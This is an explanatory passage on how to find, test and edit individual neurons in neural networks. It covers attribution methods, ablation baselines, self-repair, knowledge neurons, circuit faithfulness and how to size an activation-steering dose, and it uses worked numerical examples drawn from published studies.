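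The slope at one point can misstate a neuron's effect. Suppose m rises by 4 for each unit of activation until the activation reaches 1, and then stays flat. If the activation is 3, the slope is zero and so is the attribution, although setting the neuron to zero would lower m by 4. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the slope over several steps between a′ and a. With ten steps from 0 to 3, three fall in the rising part, so the average slope is 1.2 and the attribution is 3.6, close to the true effect of 4.

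Those ten steps also take ten backward passes. Arora and colleagues compared integrated gradients with RelP, which takes one. RelP computes the slopes on a simplified copy of the model, in which nonlinear steps such as SiLU multiply their input by a fixed factor that matches their effect on the current input. They chose neurons using 300 sentence pairs per task and tested them on 40 others. RelP did better in almost all settings. With about 200 neurons left intact and the rest set to their averages, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb form.

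Le and Li used a related method, relevance propagation, which passes the output's score backwards through the layers while keeping the total constant. They picked neurons whose relevance was unusually concentrated in a few examples of one language. Switching off the Vietnamese neurons cut accuracy on the Vietnamese test from 37.2% to 22.3%, which is no better than guessing among four options, so these neurons matter far more than the ones chosen by entropy. But it also lowered the English score from 45.8% to 35.2%, and switching off the Chinese neurons hurt Vietnamese more than Chinese.

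A high attribution therefore doesn't mean that a neuron is specific to the feature. Attributions depend heavily on the choice of a′. If there is no contrasting input and a′ is set to zero, a neuron with a large constant activation is credited with everything it adds. The neurons that Yavuz found for capital cities, which have nearly the same activation on every question, would rank high. If a′ came from a question about another capital, a − a′ would be close to zero and these neurons would no longer rank high.

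### Reading the output vector as words

An editor can also rank neurons by what they add to the output. A language model has a fixed vector for each word in its vocabulary, and compares the final residual stream with these vectors to score possible next words. Comparing a neuron's output vector with the same word vectors shows which words it promotes directly:

score for a word = output vector · word vector

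This takes a single matrix multiplication and no text. Someone who wants less French could look for neurons that promote "dans" and "avec". If a neuron's activations are mostly negative, it promotes the words with the lowest scores, as with the "John" neuron.

The formula leaves out what later layers do, so it works best for neurons near the end of the network. Both this formula and the J-lens that Shone and Dunlap used work less well for features, such as sarcasm, that have no characteristic words.

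The weights on the input side can also help find neurons. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) approximates the combined output of several attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, using only the weights and one sample text. This revealed hundreds of neurons that respond to general properties of the surrounding text, including some that never fired on the sample.

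### Searching written descriptions

If someone has already described every neuron in a model, an editor can search the descriptions without needing labelled examples, though producing them takes substantial resources. Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons, based on the passages that most activated them, their automatic descriptions and their J-lens words. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled data.

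The descriptions can be systematically wrong. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) gives the example of an image neuron for cartons labelled "cat" because cats often sit in cartons. Likewise, a neuron for spiderwebs can be labelled "spider". Also showing the labelling model contrasting images makes the labels more precise. A single description may also cover only one of a neuron's uses. In *NeuronScope* (2026), several AI agents split a neuron's activations into separate meanings and revise each description after checking it against real activations.

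| Method | Data needed | Computing cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Contrasting texts | One run per text | Favours large, noisy activations |
| AUROC, average precision | Contrasting texts with labels | One run per text, then sorting | Ignores the size of the effect |
| Sparse probing | Contrasting texts with labels | One run per text, plus fitting classifiers | Leaves out duplicate neurons |
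| Entropy of firing rates | Large samples of several categories | One run over all the text | Selects active neurons that the model may not need |
| Gradient attribution | Inputs with a measurable output, ideally in pairs | One to ten backward passes per input | Selects neurons that many other behaviours need |
| Output vector as words | None | One matrix multiplication | Misses effects that pass through later layers |
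| Written descriptions | None from the editor | High once per model, then cheap | Confuses things that often occur together |

### Detecting a feature and producing it

The first three methods select neurons that respond to a feature. Many edits are meant to change what the model writes, which requires neurons that produce the feature in its output. These are often different neurons because a model has to recognise French, for example, at the start of its computation and choose French words at the end.

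The language-specific neurons in LLaMA-2 70B show this division. The second layer has about 7,000 of them, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and each of the last four has more than 1,000. Tang and colleagues also found that the model's representations of the same text in different languages are most alike in the middle layers. They infer that the early neurons convert each language into a shared form and the late ones convert it back into words. If so, ablating the early French neurons should mainly harm the model's understanding of French, and steering the late ones should be a better way to make it write French.

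When a model reads French and answers in French, the neurons that detect French and the neurons that produce it are both active, so comparing French and English texts can't separate them. A better design adds French questions with English answers and English questions with French answers, with activations recorded separately on the question and the answer. Neurons that track the language of the question detect French, while those that track the language of the answer are better candidates for producing it, although they could be reacting to the French words already written.

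Tang and colleagues asked a model a question in Spanish, switched off its Spanish neurons and raised its Chinese ones to their usual level for Chinese text. The model answered in fluent Chinese, except that its first word was the English "Time". They edited early and late neurons together, so the example doesn't show which ones were responsible.

Gradient attribution and word readouts come closer to finding neurons that produce a feature, since both start from the output. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that downstream connections predict which features will steer a model's behaviour. The most direct test is to steer each neuron and see what the model writes, but this requires many replies. The *Neuron Persona Library* (2026) needed about 1.9 million to cover one question in one model.

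### Badly built contrasts

Methods that compare two sets of texts pick up any difference between the sets, including length, which is easy to miss. Suppose an editor records the highest activation in each text, and the French texts have 100 tokens while the English ones have 20. A neuron that fires on a random 1% of tokens in any language will fire at least once in 63% of the French texts and 18% of the English ones. Its AUROC for French is then about 0.73, although it has nothing to do with French. Cutting all texts to the same length solves this. Averaging over each text also helps, but the editor can't use the average to tell a neuron for French nouns from one for French verbs.

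Differences in topic and register cause similar trouble. If the French texts are parliamentary speeches and the English ones are product reviews, the top neurons may track formal debate instead of French. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* took its language examples from Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament, where speakers of different languages discuss the same subjects in much the same tone. Saha and colleagues matched their texts more closely by writing each prompt with the same meaning in English, Hindi and Spanish. They also propose checks with Hindi in Latin letters, because a neuron that seems to track Hindi may only track its script.

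The texts without the feature need to be chosen as carefully as the texts with it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives the example of looking for a neuron that tracks politicians. If all the texts are names of politicians and other people, a neuron for politicians will look the same as one for politics in general, which also fires on "The Democratic Party". If the texts without the feature are random words, few will be about people, and a neuron that fires on any person will score just as well as one for politicians. The editor therefore needs counterexamples that include both names of other people and political terms that don't refer to a person.

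Testing neurons on held-out examples, which weren't used to choose them, helps rule out those that scored well by chance. With ten French and ten English texts, a neuron unrelated to French has a 1 in 184,756 chance of ranking all ten French texts above all the English ones. LLaMA-2 7B has about 352,000 neurons, so about two would do so by chance even if none were related to French. On new texts, their scores would fall back to around 0.5. But new texts from the same source share its quirks, so a neuron that tracks parliamentary debate rather than French would pass again. It is better to take the held-out texts from a different source.

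It also helps to exclude neurons that are active on almost all text. Their activations are often large, so small accidental differences between the two sets can put them near the top of the ranking. The editor can run the model on a broad mix of text and drop any neuron that fires on most of it. The mix has to be balanced, because if it is 90% English, this step will also drop the neurons for English.

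### Choosing neurons for a whole task

Someone editing a model may want to improve or weaken its performance on a whole task, such as classifying sentiment, which probably draws on many features. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) look for "good" neurons that help with a task and "bad" neurons that hinder it. They turn the task into multiple-choice questions and apply integrated gradients, the technique behind earlier work on "knowledge neurons" for single facts. They score each neuron by how much it contributes to the probability of the right option relative to the other three, so a neuron that only makes all four options more likely than other words gets no credit.

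A model can also pick the right answer by luck, for example because it tends to choose B. Li and colleagues therefore ask each question three times with the options in a different order, and add up each neuron's scores. Suppose a neuron adds 0.3 to the probability of B and takes 0.1 from each of the other options. If the right answer is B once and another letter twice, its total is 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1, far less than the 0.9 it would get if the answer were always B. They then discard any neuron that ranks among the best for one question and the worst for another, and keep those with the highest and lowest totals. The method needs only five examples per task, but so few can hardly cover a task like commonsense reasoning, so the chosen neurons may partly reflect those particular questions.

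In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) choose neurons without gradients for tasks that involve images, such as captioning and reading text in pictures. They first disrupt attention heads to see which ones the task depends on. For each neuron, they multiply its activation by its output vector and compare the result with the word vectors of the right answer to measure how much the neuron contributes to that answer. They then disrupt the important heads and measure how much of the contribution disappears. A neuron ranks high if it supports the right answer using information from those heads. They argue that ranking by activation alone gives many false positives, because a very active neuron may work against the answer or add information that later attention layers filter out.

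They use the same images for every task and change only the instruction, so differences between the lists of neurons can't come from the images. They choose neurons, tune the edits and test the results on three separate sets of images. Neurons that appeared on the lists for several tasks were more important than those specific to one. Editing the neurons at the top of one task's list is therefore likely to affect other tasks too.

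## Testing whether a neuron causes the behaviour

A neuron that ranks high on one of these lists is only a candidate cause of the behaviour. An editor can test it in two ways. In a necessity test, the editor removes the neuron's contribution on inputs where the behaviour normally occurs and checks whether the behaviour stops. In a sufficiency test, the editor raises the neuron's activation on inputs where the behaviour normally doesn't occur and checks whether it appears.

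A neuron can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a model writes French whenever its evidence for French reaches 2, and two neurons supply all of that evidence. Both are active on French text and neither is active on English text. The results then depend on how much each neuron adds:

| Each neuron adds | French text, no edit | French text, one neuron removed | English text, one neuron driven to its usual level |
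|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6, French | 3, still French | 3, switches to French |
| 1.5 | 3, French | 1.5, no longer French | 1.5, stays English |

If each of the two neurons adds 3, either one is sufficient to make the model switch to French, so neither is necessary. If each adds 1.5, the model needs both to switch. But driving one of these weaker neurons to twice its usual level would also add 3, and the model would switch. A claim that a neuron is sufficient therefore means little unless it specifies how strongly the neuron was driven.

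An editor needs mainly the necessity test to stop a behaviour and the sufficiency test to produce one. The model may also depend on the neuron for many other things, so the editor has to check that ablating it leaves unrelated behaviour intact.

### What to put in the neuron's place

Zero is the simplest replacement value for an ablated neuron, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5.2 on French text and 4.8 on English text, so nearly all of its output is constant. A later neuron detects questions. It adds the early neuron's activation to a signal that is 1 for questions and 0 for statements, and has a bias of −5:

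question detector = max(0, early neuron + question signal − 5)

On English text, the question detector then has these activations:

| Value of the early neuron | Question | Statement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 (no edit) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.0 (mean ablation) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5.2 (resampled from a French text) | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Zeroing the early neuron stops the detector from telling questions from statements, although the early neuron carries no information about questions. During training, the detector's bias adapted to a constant input of about 5 from it, so the detector can't fire without that input. Mean ablation and resampling remove the small difference between French and English but leave the detector working.

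*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives the same explanation for whole attention heads and MLP layers. These components all read from and write to one residual stream, so zeroing an irrelevant one can push relevant ones outside their usual range. When the researchers used zero ablation, they had to leave more components intact to keep the model performing well.

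Whether the zero result is misleading depends on the editor's goal. An editor who plans to zero the neuron in a working model should test it with zero, because that model will actually lose the question detector. To find out what information the neuron carries, the editor should use the mean or resampling instead.

Mean ablation and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the reference texts, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, and preserve whatever is constant. Their effects therefore depend heavily on the choice of texts. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on French text and 0 on English text. Its mean over French texts is 2, so replacing its activation with that mean changes nothing on French text. Its mean over an equal mix of both languages is 1, which leaves half of the French signal and adds the same amount to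 English text. A value resampled from an English text is 0, which removes the French signal completely.

The mean of 1 is also a value that this neuron never takes. Resampling avoids that problem because each value comes from a real input, though the value may not fit the rest of the network's current activations. The result depends on which input supplies the value, so the editor has to average over many inputs.

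Mean ablation sometimes does more damage than zero ablation. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that setting channels of an image network to their means was significantly more damaging than setting them to zero. This is probably because the channels used ReLU, which often outputs exactly zero, so zero was a more typical value than the mean.

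*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes ablating a neuron by setting it to its most common activation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, search for the constant that gives the lowest loss. If ablation with that constant still raises the loss, the damage must come from losing information that varies with the input, because no other constant would give a lower loss.

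### When the rest of the network makes up for the loss

A neuron that fails the necessity test may still be useful in normal operation. The duplicate French neurons are an example of redundancy, because the remaining neuron already supplied enough evidence by itself and did nothing different after the ablation. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found redundancy in image classifiers, where several units represented some of the same features. Some units mattered for most classes, others for only a few, and some for none.

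In self-repair, later parts of the network change their output after an ablation and so reduce its effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated one attention layer of a language model at a time and found that another layer compensated. Surprisingly, this also happened in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training and so might be expected to teach a network to compensate for missing parts.

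Compensation can come from a backup that starts to contribute more, or from a component that normally suppresses an answer and now suppresses it less. Suppose an attention head adds 3 points to the lead of the right answer. A later suppressing head takes away 1, and a backup head adds 0.2:

| Component | Before ablation | After ablation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated head | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Suppressing head | −1 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
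| Backup head | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.7 |
| Total lead | 2.2 | 0.7 | −1.5 |

The head contributed 3 points, but the lead falls by only 1.5 because the other two heads make up the remaining 1.5. *Copy Suppression* (2023) calculates each later component's share of the self-repair by dividing its change by the sum of all the changes. In this example, the suppressing head accounts for 0.8 / 1.5, or 53%. In a real task, where GPT-2 had to complete a sentence with the right name, two suppressing heads accounted for 39%.

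That experiment used one narrow task, but *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested attention heads on general text and found self-repair in many later layers of several models. The repair was imperfect and noisy, and the amount varied from head to head. Some of it came from a small set of "erasure" neurons in the MLP layers, which normally cancel part of what earlier components have written and cancel less when an ablation has removed some of it.

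Most of this evidence concerns attention heads and whole layers, which write far more to the residual stream than one neuron does. Removing a single neuron may cause less compensation, though the truth detectors described earlier responded to the ablation of one core neuron.

An editor can measure self-repair by running the ablation twice, once normally and once with all later components held at their original outputs. In the example above, the lead would fall by 1.5 in the normal run and by 3 with the later components held fixed. The fall of 3 measures what the head contributes in ordinary use, but the fall of 1.5 is the better prediction of the edit's effect, because the later components will still compensate when someone uses the edited model. If the two figures differ greatly, the editor may have to ablate the compensating components as well.

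### Selective units in image classifiers

A dispute in 2018 showed how much the result of an ablation test depends on what the researcher measures. Many researchers had looked for units that respond to one kind of image, on the assumption that such units are especially important. Morcos and colleagues tested this assumption with a measure of selectivity:

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and b is its mean activation on all other classes. A unit with means of 4 and 1 scores 0.6, and a unit active for only one class scores 1.

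Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 images, which have ten classes, it was −0.428, meaning that ablating selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, there was also no sign that selective units mattered more. They concluded that studying networks through their most selective units may be misleading.

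But they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. A wheel detector would score low because wheels appear in many classes of vehicle. They had also measured damage to the network as a whole. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that measuring overall damage hides what a single unit does.

Zhou and colleagues ablated a unit that responds to beds in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Ablating a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. Because the 365 classes are equally common, getting every photograph in one class wrong would lower overall accuracy by at most 100/365, or about 0.27 points.

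For more than half of the units in one layer, ablating the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. This probably overstates how specialised the units are, since it uses only the worst result across 365 classes, and some class will do badly by chance even if an ablation only scrambles a few predictions. The better evidence is that the damaged classes matched what the units respond to. Ablating the waterfall unit, for example, also affected fountains and hot springs.

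Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered that class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had a negligible effect. Random units are an easy baseline to beat here, because the search selects units for the same kind of damage that the experiment measures.

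Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), two of whom were among the original researchers, accepted in their review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that a unit's selectivity is related to how much ablating it damages the worst-hit class. But they described the correlation as relatively weak. Its size was about 0.22, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Some highly selective units were critical for individual classes, but many were unimportant.

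The two sides' results are compatible. A neuron's selectivity suggests which behaviour an edit would damage, if any, but is weak evidence of whether damage will occur. An editor should therefore measure the particular behaviour the neuron seems to track, because that behaviour can collapse while the score on a general benchmark barely changes.

### Removing and inserting objects in images

Classifiers are better suited to testing whether units are necessary for a behaviour than whether they are sufficient, because they output only a label. With a generator, researchers can see whether activating some units produces an object. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to turn random numbers into realistic pictures. They counted a set of units as the cause of an object only if the object disappeared when they forced the units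 off and appeared when they forced them on.

They first looked for units whose activation overlapped with an object in the picture. They then used an optimisation procedure to find the set with the largest effect, usually keeping 20 of the 512 units in a layer. "Off" meant zero. "On" meant a fixed value for each unit, equal to its average activation at places where the object is present. They scored each set as follows:

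average causal effect = amount of the object with the units on − amount with the units off

This score combines the two tests, so it can hide a failure in one of them. Suppose trees normally cover 30% of a picture. One set of units raises this to 90% when on and leaves it at 30% when off. Another raises it to 60% when on and lowers it to 0% when off. Both score 60 points, but the first set is useless for removing trees. An editor should report the two effects separately.

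Forcing off 20 units associated with people removed most of the people from pictures of conference rooms, and the same procedure worked for curtains and windows. It made tables and chairs smaller and sparser but rarely eliminated them. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms, though they were easy to remove from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the network has learned that the scene always contains it. They didn't test this explanation, and it is also possible that more than 20 units support those objects.

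Forcing on 20 door units in pictures of churches could add a door to a building, especially where there was already a window or brickwork, but not to the sky or a tree. The new door matched the building's style and orientation. The change grew as it passed through the next layers, but it had less influence on the final layers when the location was unsuitable for a door. The units were therefore sufficient to produce a door only in some contexts, and testing them only on buildings would have overstated their effect.

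Bau and colleagues also used ablation to repair generated images. They spent about ten minutes inspecting the pictures that activated each unit most and found 20 units associated with visible flaws. Ablating these units reduced a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 43.16 to 27.14. As a control, they ablated 20 random units, which barely changed the distance (43.17). People preferred the repaired pictures to the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for pictures made with the random units ablated.

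### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) later applied similar tests to facts in a language model in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They used BERT, which fills in missing words, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___". They ranked neurons by gradient attribution and kept those that ranked high for many wordings of the same fact. This left about four of the model's 36,864 neurons for each fact.

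Dai and colleagues found that setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. When they repeated both edits on neurons chosen because they were highly active, the probability fell by only 1.47% after zeroing and 1.27% after doubling. This control shows that strong activity alone didn't make a neuron important for the fact.

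The effects are still modest. These percentages are relative, so a right answer with a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43, and BERT would still give that answer if the next most likely word had a probability of 0.20. The doubling experiment also does not fully test sufficiency, because the prompts already asked for the fact. It shows that the neurons can strengthen an answer that was already a candidate, but not that they can introduce the fact where it would otherwise be absent.

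Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 of their roughly four neurons, while facts of different types shared almost none. Ablating the neurons for Dublin could therefore also weaken the model's recall of other capitals. Dai and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept and noted that some types of fact may require changes to more neurons.

The name "knowledge neurons" suggests more than the method shows, because the same method also finds neurons for grammar. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the agreement between a word like "this" or "these" and its noun, and found one neuron for singular and one for plural. The search selected the plural neuron for every pair of words with "these" or "those", so grammar was as easy to localise as facts.

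When Niu and colleagues zeroed the plural neuron, the probability of all the plural words they tested fell and that of most singular ones rose. These included words they hadn't used to find the neuron, such as "several". Zeroing it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but occurs more often with plural ones. They concluded that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together as well as the grammatical rule.

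The edits also rarely changed the model's choice. On four sets of agreement tests, they made 2.0% to 5.2% of the model's correct choices wrong. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which the method produced the intended new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. They argue that these neurons hold a high concentration of information, but that the rest of the network determines the final choice.

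This is a strong objection to the claim that four neurons store a fact. It doesn't refute the causal results, since changing those neurons shifted the probabilities in the expected direction and changing the control neurons barely did. For anyone editing a model, the main lesson is to report how often the answer changes as well as how far its probability moves, because a 29% fall in probability can sound like a successful deletion even when the model would still give the same answer.

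### Circuits in a current language model

More recent work tests larger sets of neurons and gets much more complete control. The study of subject–verb agreement by Arora and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons. They call the selected set a circuit and test it in two ways. To measure faithfulness, they keep the circuit intact and set all other neurons to their means. To measure completeness, they set the circuit to its means and keep everything else intact. In both cases they record the right verb form's lead over the wrong one and rescale it:

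score = (lead after the edit − lead with all neurons ablated) / (normal lead − lead with all neurons ablated)

Suppose the normal lead is 5 points and ablating all neurons reduces it to 0.5. If the lead is 4.7 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (4.7 − 0.5) / (5 − 0.5), or 0.93. If the lead is 0.8 with only the circuit ablated, completeness is (0.8 − 0.5) / (5 − 0.5), or 0.07. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name.

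The circuits of about 100 to 200 neurons described earlier did well on both tests, and the larger ones scored nearly perfectly. The completeness result is particularly informative about redundancy, because hundreds of thousands of other neurons could not make up for the loss when the researchers ablated the circuit. The main findings also held with zero ablation, so they don't depend on the choice of replacement value.

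Faithfulness is a weaker kind of sufficiency than the one in the French example. The circuit's neurons keep the activations that the sentence gives them, so a high score shows that they can carry the information about grammatical number without help from other neurons. It doesn't show that driving them would make a model write "are" after a singular subject. The attention layers, which aren't part of the count, also have to carry information from the subject to the verb's position. The count treats the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two items, so ablating these neurons at every position is a broader edit than the one the researchers made.

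Arora and colleagues then steered neurons in the chat version of the model, using questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The researchers used attribution to identify 257 neurons, selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

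The researchers multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer, although its neurons had high attributions and fitting descriptions. Because the researchers chose the factor separately for each group, the five successes show that control was possible on this question, but not that a factor fixed in advance would have worked.

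Arora and colleagues tested a single neuron more systematically. They took the neuron with the highest attribution in the "say a capital" group and, on 50 questions of the same kind, multiplied its activation by factors from 0 (complete ablation) to 2 in steps of 0.25. In most of the questions, scaling this neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

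That is a far larger effect than the knowledge neurons had, and it didn't require pushing the activation to an extreme or reversing its sign. A model that answers "Texas" has still found the right state, so the neuron seems to affect the step from a state to its capital. The same neuron worked for many different states, so it probably has little to do with which capital the model names. But all 50 questions used the same style of wording, so an editor would have to test separately whether the neuron also controls the answer when someone asks for the capital of Texas directly.

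## Choosing the edit and its strength

Arora and colleagues changed the "say a capital" neuron by multiplying its activation. They could instead have fixed the activation at one value or added a constant to it, which would have given very different results on some inputs. So an editor who has found a neuron that matters still has to decide how to change its activation and by how much.

### The edits one by one

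Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0 on an English text, 1 on an English text with a few French words, and 4 on a French text. Its mean over a broad mix of text is 0.5. Each edit turns these activations into the following:

| Edit | English | Mixed | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set to the mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Multiply by 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Multiply by −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
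| Clamp to 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Add 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Set to zero if between 3 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Ablation sets the neuron's activation to zero or to its mean. Multiplying the activation scales the neuron's response, so it is useful for strengthening or weakening something the model already does, but not for producing French on text where the neuron is inactive. A negative factor reverses the neuron's contribution.

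Clamping overwrites the activation with the same value at every position, as OpenAI did with the sentiment neuron. The rest of the network then receives the signal for French all the time, so the neuron no longer indicates where the French is. Adding a constant preserves that information, but it can push the neuron well beyond its usual range on text that already has the feature. The last edit in the table acts only within a chosen range of activation, so it removes the strong response to French and leaves the weak one unchanged.

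Some of these edits are equivalent. Setting a neuron to zero is the same as multiplying its activation by 0 or clamping it to 0, and setting it to the mean is the same as clamping it to the mean. Clamping to 4 and adding 4 give the same result where the activation would otherwise be zero, as in the English column. The results are also similar when the value clamped to or added is much larger than the neuron's normal activation. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) treats clamping and adding as one operation because both move the residual stream along the neuron's output vector.

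Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 are exceptions because they rescale the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream. Suppose the rescaled output always has a length of 10 and the stream has a length of 50. The layer can't add a vector longer than 10, no matter how high the editor sets one neuron's activation, and a higher activation only shrinks the other neurons' contributions. The editor can avoid this limit by adding the neuron's output vector directly to the stream after the rescaling.

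### Writing the change into the weights

Most of these edits can also be made permanent by changing the model's parameters. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by 0.5 has the same effect as multiplying its activation by 0.5 on every input. Adding 4 to the activation at every position is the same as adding four times the output vector to the layer's output bias, a constant that some layers add to their result. Many recent models have no such bias, so the editor would have to create one. To clamp the neuron to 4, the editor makes the same change to the bias and then replaces the output vector with zeros. A range-limited edit has no such equivalent, because whether it applies depends on the activation on each input.

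Scaling the weights on the input side is riskier. In a ReLU neuron, halving the input weights and the bias halves the activation. In a gated neuron, halving the up weights also halves the activation, but the effect of halving the gate weights depends on the gate sum. If the gate uses SiLU, halving a gate sum of 2 lowers the gate's output from 1.76 to 0.73, a cut of 58%, while halving a gate sum of −1 shrinks the output's magnitude by only 30%.

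A permanent edit takes no extra computation, and the edited model runs on any software that runs the original. An edit made while the model runs is easier to adjust or switch off, so it is better while the editor is still looking for the right strength.

### Measuring a push

As with the ranking scores, a change in activation means little without the length of the neuron's output vector. The length of the residual stream matters too, because it varies from layer to layer. The dose takes both into account. The vector that the edit adds to the stream has this length:

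added length = change in activation × output-vector length

The dose is this length as a fraction of the stream's typical length, so:

change in activation × output-vector length = dose × typical residual length

Dividing both sides by the output-vector length gives the formula that an editor needs:

change in activation = dose × typical residual length ÷ output-vector length

For a dose of 0.3, a typical residual length of 50 and an output vector of length 2, the change in activation is 0.3 × 50 ÷ 2 = 7.5. This adds a vector of length 15, which is 30% of 50. A neuron whose output vector has length 0.5 would need a change of 30 for the same dose. A negative dose lowers the activation.

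Chawla and Dhiman (2026) use this formula in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*. Their typical length is the median over the tokens of a reference passage, excluding the first token, measured after the layer in question. They point out that the same nominal dose gives a different push if the reference passage changes, so it helps to report the residual length along with the dose.

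If the added vector is at right angles to the stream, a dose of 0.3 changes the stream's direction more than its length. Adding a vector of length 15 to a stream of length 50 gives a new length of √(50² + 15²), or about 52.2, an increase of only 4% rather than 30%.

Multiplications have a dose too, but it varies with the input, because multiplying an activation a by k changes it by (k − 1) × a. If the activation is 4 and the lengths are again 50 and 2, doubling it gives a dose of 0.16, and multiplying it by −3 gives a dose of −0.64. On text where the neuron is inactive, both doses are zero. A factor of −3 can therefore be a very strong edit on the inputs where the neuron is most active.

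### Why weak pushes do nothing and strong ones break the text

Liu's explanation starts from the fact that each later layer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before reading it. Lengthening the stream has no effect by itself, so a push works by rotating the stream towards the neuron's output vector. If the two start at right angles, a dose g gives:

alignment with the output vector = g / √(1 + g²)

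An alignment of 0 means that the stream has no component along the vector, and 1 means that it points exactly along it. Everything else in the stream shrinks to 1 / √(1 + g²) of its former size after rescaling:

| Dose | Rotation | Alignment | What remains of the original stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3° | 0.05 | 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 17° | 0.29 | 96% |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 71% |
| 1.5 | 56° | 0.83 | 55% |
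| 3 | 72° | 0.95 | 32% |

At a dose of 0.05, later layers receive almost the same input as they would without the edit. The reply changes only if another word scores higher than the one the model would have chosen, and such a small rotation rarely causes that. At a dose of 3, the neuron's output vector overwhelms most of the information about the text in the stream. Later layers then receive nearly the same input at every position, and the model repeats itself or produces scrambled words.

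In six architectures, the measured alignment matched the formula to two decimal places. Useful doses are high enough to change the behaviour but too low to make the text collapse. One neuron in Qwen3-4B makes the model answer in Chinese instead of English, and one in Llama-3.1-8B makes that model multiply instead of add. Switches like these happened at an alignment of about 0.3, or a dose of about 0.31. A neuron in Qwen3.5-2B that makes the model answer simple sums with "mathematically impossible" needed an alignment of about 0.6, or a dose of 0.75.

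Qwen and Llama models collapsed at doses of about 1.4 to 1.7, well above what all three switches need. The Gemma models that Liu tested collapsed at about 0.31, the dose at which the easiest switches only begin to work in the other families, so those Gemma models may have no usable dose.

Liu also tried to predict whether a usable dose existed for each of 15 new neurons. The predictions were right for 11, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right for 10. The geometry explains well why a push can be too weak or too strong, but it does not yet help much to predict whether a particular neuron will work. An editor still has to try a range of doses. The editor also has to test them on long enough replies, because the dose needed for a switch depends on how much text the model writes.

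Chawla and Dhiman ran such a sweep on neuron 7515 in layer 9 of Qwen3.5-4B. Pushing it up makes a fictional texting partner more guarded. They had three language models rate the distance in each reply from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (holding back), without knowing which edit had produced it. In the final round, the three raters gave these averages:

| Edit | Average distance |
|---|---|
| None | 1.08 to 1.17 |
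| Three random neurons, dose 0.3 | 1.17 to 2.00 |
| Chosen neuron, dose 0.3 | 2.58 to 2.96 |
| Chosen neuron, dose 0.4 | 3.08 to 3.29 |

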